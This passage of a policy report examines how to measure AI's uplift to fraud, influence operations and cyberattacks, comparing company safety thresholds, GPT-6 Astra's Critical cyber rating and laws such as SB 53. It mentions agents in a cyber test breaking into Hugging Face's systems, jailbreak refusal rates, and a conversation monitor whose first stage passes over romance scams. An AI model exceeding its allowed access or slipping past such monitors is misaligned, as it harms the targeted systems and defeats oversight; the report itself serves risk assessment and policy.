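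OpenAI's October 2026 account of two influence campaigns also distinguishes how much text AI produced from what effect it had. In the first campaign, Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that local employees, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, produced much of the centre's research. But the operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt official denials.

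The operatives mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) also describes operatives updating their bosses. These reports give investigators an unusual view of a campaign, but their writers have a reason to exaggerate. A claim that a story succeeded is therefore weak evidence unless someone finds the story in circulation.

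In the second campaign, Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles and to write to editors. Their AI-written social media comments drew little attention, but one outlet that published their articles had almost 2 million Facebook followers. OpenAI said that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

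OpenAI and Anthropic both rate the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six.

| Operation | What AI mainly did | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| About 70 fake news sites run by an advertising firm | Wrote or rewrote articles, at least 8,913 of which appeared | Category Two |
| Pro-Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic | Wrote scripts and posts, and helped to manage staff | Category Four |
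| Fake research centre in Latin America | Wrote internal reports, and some forged material | Category Five |

The operation with the most AI-written articles reached the fewest people. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Anthropic says it disrupted the news-site operation early, before the sites could build a real audience. But the radio operation's reach came from its station, which dates from 2017, rather than from AI. Easily produced text adds little if an operation has no way to get it in front of people. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, similarly accepts that AI can raise the quantity and quality of influence campaigns but leaves open whether they change public opinion.

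Companies often play down a case because the attackers did nothing new. OpenAI said that its model gave one phishing operation no novel offensive abilities and that the users mainly wanted "incremental efficiency in existing workflows". If that efficiency let them send more messages, it was uplift in volume, which a report that covers only novelty would miss.

### Why a total can't reveal its cause

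Crime statistics count losses whatever tools the criminals used, so they aren't limited to what one company can see, but they also can't show what AI contributed. Americans reported losing $12.5 billion to internet crime in 2023 and $16.6 billion in 2024, according to the FBI's annual reports. The number of complaints fell slightly, so the rise came from larger losses per complaint. In the UK, the banks' trade body, UK Finance, put fraud losses at about £1.17 billion in both years.

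People in both countries could use the same chatbots, but nobody knows what the losses would have been without AI. The American figures therefore can't show that AI increases fraud, nor can the British ones show that it doesn't.

| Invented losses (£ million) | Year before | This year | This year without AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses rise for other reasons | 100 | 133 | 133 | 0 |
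| Losses rise partly because of AI | 100 | 133 | 110 | 23 |
| Better bank checks hide AI's effect | 100 | 100 | 80 | 20 |

AI adds almost as much in the last row as in the row above, although the last row's total is flat. The American total could have risen because more people reported their losses, or because a few kinds of investment fraud took more from each victim. The British total could have stayed flat because banks blocked more payments. The two figures also cover different losses, since the FBI counts what victims of many kinds of internet crime report, and UK Finance counts money stolen from its members' customers.

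A steady percentage can also hide a rise in the number of software flaws that attackers exploit. In November 2026, Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reported that the year's total had passed 100,000. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI, and the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

If the share of flaws that attackers exploited stayed at 1.4%, the number exploited would still have at least doubled, from fewer than 700 of the previous year's total of under 50,000 to 1,400 of 100,000. That increase wouldn't prove that AI helped attackers. Many of the people using AI to find flaws want to repair them, and attackers might have found some of the exploited flaws anyway. Attackers may also not yet have used flaws recorded in October, so the count could still rise. The count also doesn't show how many victims each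 exploited flaw produced.

Asking whether AI played a part in each crime wouldn't solve the problem. Victims often can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote a message. Criminals know, but nearly all of them might answer yes. The scam workers interviewed since late 2024 all used ChatGPT in their daily work, often just for translation. If nearly every fraud involves some AI, recording only that AI was used will soon do almost nothing to distinguish one case from another.

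### Proposals for better records

One proposal is to collect incidents in shared databases. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, already runs a public monitor that draws on news reports, but its entries can leave out important details. An August 2026 entry, OECD's *OpenAI Blocks Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used for Disinformation Campaign* (2026), describes a campaign of AI-generated posts and manipulated academic content. The campaign involved a supposed expert institute, which OpenAI exposed in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere online, and the AI-written material was mainly promotional, according to Bitdefender.

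The campaign would add one AI incident to a count of entries, though much of it was old-fashioned plagiarism. The count also rises whenever companies publish more reports or journalists write about them. To help measure uplift, an entry would need to record which tasks AI did, how long they took, what the criminals had used before and what the victims lost. The database would also need to include failed attempts, because a success rate can't be calculated from successes alone.

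Guru and colleagues want shared categories for what AI agents do. MITRE ATT&CK lists individual techniques but has no entry for an agent that links them together and decides what to do next. The espionage group from November 2025 received the maximum risk score, but it used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk users each did. Anthropic is discussing new categories with MITRE, and it contributed data to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. Common categories would let companies combine their records and perhaps recognise a group that had moved from one model to another, but they wouldn't provide a comparison group.

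Staggered releases might show how much AI helps criminals, through the region-by-region comparisons that Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested. Researchers would have to compare the regions where the criminals are, but losses are usually recorded where the victims live, which may be on another continent. Criminals can also get around regional limits. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia, yet the Russian operators in its October report used it from there by disguising their location.

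A company could give a new model to a random half of its existing accounts a month early, then compare how much misuse it found in each half. This would remove many differences between early and late users, but the company would still see only what happened on its own service. Someone in the later half could also open a second account, and determined criminals would be the most likely to do so.

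## How uplift findings enter release decisions and law

An uplift figure affects a release only if someone has specified in advance how much uplift would matter. AI developers try to do this in safety frameworks, which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If a model crosses a threshold, the company needs to strengthen safeguards before releasing it, and sometimes before developing it further. These frameworks cover cyberattacks unevenly, rarely cover manipulation, and barely cover fraud.

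### Thresholds at four companies

The table summarises the wording in four frameworks. Anterola and colleagues collected the cyber thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

| Framework | Cyber abuse | Manipulation | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" if the model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets; "Critical" if it can attack hardened ones without human direction | No threshold | No threshold |
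| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Ability to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings, with added harm on the same scale | No threshold |
| Meta, February 2025 | Automated break-ins to well-protected company networks, among other outcomes | No threshold | Widespread economic damage from scams run on a large scale |
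| Anthropic, February 2026 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

The previous version of Anthropic's framework described a worrying level of cyber capability but said the exact threshold wasn't yet clear. The February 2026 version dropped the cyber category, although the company still tests for cyber capability. In September 2026, OpenAI was still applying its 2025 thresholds, although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was already rewriting its framework.

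Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind specifies whether the person getting help is a beginner or an expert. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on how much harm the model adds compared with a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. A model that can break into company networks but costs more per attack than hiring a criminal might therefore reach OpenAI's High level while adding too little harm to reach Google DeepMind's threshold. Meta's 2025 framework set a stricter test for its top level, which applied only if the model would uniquely enable one of the outcomes it listed.

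Trial results are hard to connect to any of these thresholds. RAND estimated that AI raised novices' completion rate on an easy attack by 18 percentage points. That estimate can't show whether a model crosses OpenAI's threshold, because OpenAI doesn't define the threshold in terms of human performance. Comparing the estimate with Google DeepMind's threshold would require a risk model that converts the 18-point increase into expected harm, and a numerical definition of "severe".

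### Why fraud and persuasion are mostly missing

OpenAI tracked persuasion under its Preparedness Framework until April 2025, when *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed it. The company said it would instead address the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the new framework tracks a capability only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Fraud is clearly plausible and measurable, but it isn't novel, since people already commit it every day, and most of it builds up gradually. An increase in the amount of ordinary fraud, however large, would therefore not be enough by itself for the framework to track a capability.

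OpenAI also sets a high bar for severity, defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, AI would have to raise that by 40% to add $200 billion.

The industry's reasoning, according to the Frontier Model Forum, is that broader policies cover ordinary risks, while the frameworks add scrutiny where a harm could be sudden or permanent and leave no time to respond. A company can respond to fraud after release by watching for scams, banning the accounts and adjusting the model, so preventing fraud doesn't seem worth making honest users wait for the model.

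This is a reasonable argument for a model that the company runs itself and can monitor well. It's much weaker for a model that people can download, because the developer can't ban anyone from using a copy. It also depends on somebody noticing a gradual rise and acting on it. A banned fraudster may just move to another provider, and among the frameworks in the table, only Meta's set a level at which scam losses would be too high.

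Leaving fraud out also affects which safeguards apply to a conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor that scans all conversations. The first stage checks whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, and only those that do go on to a closer review. A romance scam concerns neither, so the monitor won't send it to closer review unless it also involves something like hacking. The model can still refuse to help with the scam, and OpenAI can still catch it through its fraud investigations.

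### From test results to a Critical rating

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6 Astra is the clearest published example of cyber tests changing a release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level, and two days later it released the model with new restrictions.

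A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

OpenAI cited several kinds of evidence:

- **Known flaws.** Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of published browser flaws, but it may have seen some of them in training. In one task it failed with the flaw it had been given, then succeeded by recalling a different one.
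- **Recent flaws.** OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed too recently to be in the training data. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, and found two unknown flaws along the way.
- **Real software.** Experts gave Astra a browser and an operating system to attack, and contributed no ideas of their own. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but that copy lacked some protections. Adapting the attack to the official version took another 12 hours. The operating system took less than 12.
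- **Outside tests.** Irregular's challenges, described earlier, also showed a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, but the company saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

The last two results support different conclusions. OpenAI's experts describe success against two hardened systems, while Irregular saw no successes at the highest level of protection. OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, so the rating depended on judgement about what counts as hardened and how far two successes generalise. Since OpenAI regards its tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, rating Astra as Critical was the cautious choice.

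None of the cyber evidence measures uplift in the sense of comparing people with and without the model. OpenAI says it considered whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attack requires, but it published no figures for this. For biological risks, it does refer to earlier uplift studies in laboratories. The lack of cyber uplift data matters less for an agent that needs only a goal, because a beginner can supply one as well as an expert can.

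The rating required protections against criminals using Astra and against Astra attacking something without permission. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after agents in a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI added encryption of Astra's model files, monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions, and training to resist attempts to get round its refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the time on a set of such attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's safety advisers and then its leadership judged the protections sufficient for release.

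Much now depends on who the user is. The system card reports how often Astra completed requests for a working demonstration of a software flaw. Defenders use these demonstrations to check how serious a flaw is.

| Type of access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| Standard | 2.4% |
| Daybreak Blue, for vetted defenders | 92% |

A criminal who took over a vetted account would therefore get far more help than one who signed up normally. OpenAI requires extra account security for Daybreak Blue and lists compromised accounts among the threats it plans for.

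EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that the next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, received the same Critical cyber rating in November. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) supports the rating for both Astra models, but it isn't evidence about the safeguards, which AISI had switched off.

### What system cards report about fraud and manipulation

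In February 2025, the GPT-4.5 system card gave scores for the persuasion tests MakeMePay and MakeMeSay. The GPT-6 Astra card has no section on persuasion or fraud, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Losing the old scores matters little because they were weak evidence of how well a model persuades people, but the newer cards don't include a better test.

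The Astra card mentions fraud once in its overview, where it says the model acts more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when someone asks an agent to help commit it. The evidence comes from difficult cases based on real conversations, where graders check whether the model's answers and actions comply with OpenAI's policies. This measures the model's willingness to help, but doesn't show how much money a fraudster could make with the help it still gives, how many victims one person could handle, or what each attempt would cost. OpenAI also warns that it chose cases earlier models had handled badly, so the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

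Google DeepMind, which tracks manipulation, tested Gemini 3 Pro on more than 10,000 people. A threshold gives a company a reason to check whether a model has crossed it, though one example can't prove that tracking a harm leads a company to measure it.

### Legal duties in the EU, California and New York

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model.

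| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber abuse | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those that AI makes easier for people to carry out | Cyberattacks by AI without meaningful human oversight |
| Manipulation | Strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers | Not listed |
| Fraud | Not listed separately | Theft by AI without meaningful human oversight, including theft by deception |
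| Minimum harm | No fixed amount | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property loss, from a single incident |

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework*, alongside its Preparedness Framework, to meet both sets of rules. The EU code names harmful manipulation as a risk that developers must assess, which in effect brings back a subject that OpenAI removed from its own thresholds. The code lists human uplift studies among the methods developers can use, but doesn't require them.

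California's definition leaves out most of what uplift trials on fraud and hacking measure, which is how well a person does with AI's help. If a scam worker uses a chatbot to draft messages, the theft doesn't count, however much is stolen, because the worker is still in charge. The law does cover expert-level assistance to people when it involves biological or other weapons of mass destruction.

An agent that ran the scam by itself could meet SB 53's description, but the losses would also have to come from one incident. If 500 gangs each used the same model to steal $3 million, the total would be $1.5 billion, but no single theft would come near $1 billion. If one agent stole the same total from 50,000 people in a coordinated campaign, a court might treat that as one incident, though the law doesn't settle the question. SB 53 also excludes information that people can find in much the same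 form from sources other than AI models. This exclusion is in effect a legal baseline without AI, and it is more useful for judging the instructions a model gives than the work an agent does.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The final version follows California's law closely, so harm made up of many small losses will probably fall outside it too.

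Uplift findings are more likely to count under EU law. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk refers to a model's reach and to harms that can spread widely, and it sets no minimum amount of harm for a single event. But the risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. In AISI's fraud study, a small, freely downloadable model with its safeguards removed gave the most usable help. A developer could therefore argue that ordinary fraud isn't a risk specific to advanced models. That argument would be less convincing for scams that AI agents run from start to finish.

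One huge loss should arguably be treated differently from many small ones. A single $1 billion attack may close hospitals or stop payments before anyone can react, whereas banks and police can respond to a series of scams as it develops. But the scams may harm their victims more, because a large company can usually survive a loss that its insurer partly covers, while a retired person may never recover their savings.

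### Expected harm as a common threshold

Adding up expected harm would count many small losses as well as a single large one. A million thefts of $1,000 each year total $1 billion, the same as one $1 billion theft each year. Anterola and colleagues propose expected harm as a common unit for companies' thresholds, and their cyber model includes phishing as well as attacks on networks.

Anterola and colleagues estimate, in the calculation described earlier, that cybercrime would cost roughly $67 billion more a year if a model like Claude Mythos Preview were open to the public. To keep the added cost below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them. It could try to do this by checking users' identities, monitoring them and protecting the model from theft. The researchers present the 1.5% as a target for auditors,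 who would need data on how often criminals pass the identity checks or evade the monitoring.

The paper takes its $1 billion figure from SB 53 and acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because the law applies the figure to a single incident and the paper's model applies it to a year.

The obvious objection is false precision, because the target changes with the uncertain starting estimate for the cost of cybercrime.

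| Starting estimate of cybercrime | Harm added by public release | Access that keeps it below $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion a year | $13 billion | 7.5% |
| $500 billion a year | $67 billion | 1.5% |
| $1 trillion a year | $133 billion | 0.75% |

How much the choice of row matters depends on the decision. Public release is far above $1 billion in every row, so on these assumptions a regulator wouldn't need to know which row is right. A company that had cut access to 3% would pass in the top row and fail in the other two. For biological risks, Anterola and colleagues decided the evidence was too thin to support any number.

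The proposed minimum threshold depends on what a model can do rather than on dollars. Its lowest level applies when a model can complete AISI's 32-step network attack at all, using up to 100 million tokens and a fixed test set-up. Higher levels would cover finding unknown flaws and breaking into hardened targets without help. To stop one lucky run from triggering the threshold, the rule requires the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the specified method, the lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds even once. One success in ten runs, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25%. To guard against luck, the rule would have to require at least two successes or a lower end above some chosen figure.

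Nobody could yet enforce a threshold shared by all developers. Anterola and colleagues point out that SB 53 penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, not for missing a common standard.

### Compulsory uplift reporting

Based on RAND's trial, Aguirre and colleagues recommend that regulators require developers to report how much uplift their models could give. They also want standard uplift benchmarks for cyberattacks and a widely accessible database that links AI misuse with malicious activity online.

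If a rule only required developers to report uplift results, they could comply without revealing much. A developer could give the control group a rival's chatbot, or test only 40 people per group and report "no significant uplift". The rule would also have to adopt reporting standards like those described earlier, and cover volume and cost as well as success rates.

Some results could help criminals. OpenAI withheld the names of the products Astra broke into and the details of the attacks because the flaws might still be unpatched. It also keeps a fuller internal report on its safeguards. An uplift trial could be sensitive too if it showed which stage of a crime AI helps with most. But a fraudster would learn little from a headline result, such as a 15-point rise with its uncertainty interval, that they couldn't learn from an afternoon with the model. Developers could publish the headline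 result and give the stage-by-stage results to a regulator.

The largest AI companies can probably afford trials with human participants. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for weaknesses in Astra's safeguards used 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip, which would cost $200,000 at an assumed $1 an hour. Paying 280 people $50 an hour for an eight-hour trial would cost $112,000, plus the cost of staff and a realistic test environment. A small developer might not be able to afford either.

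Human trials can take longer than the gap between model releases. RAND's trial ran from September to January and its results appeared in May, while OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. A rule that required a full human trial before every release would either delay the release by months or produce figures for a model the company had already replaced. Regulators could instead accept tests of the model alone for each new agent and ask for human trials at longer intervals.
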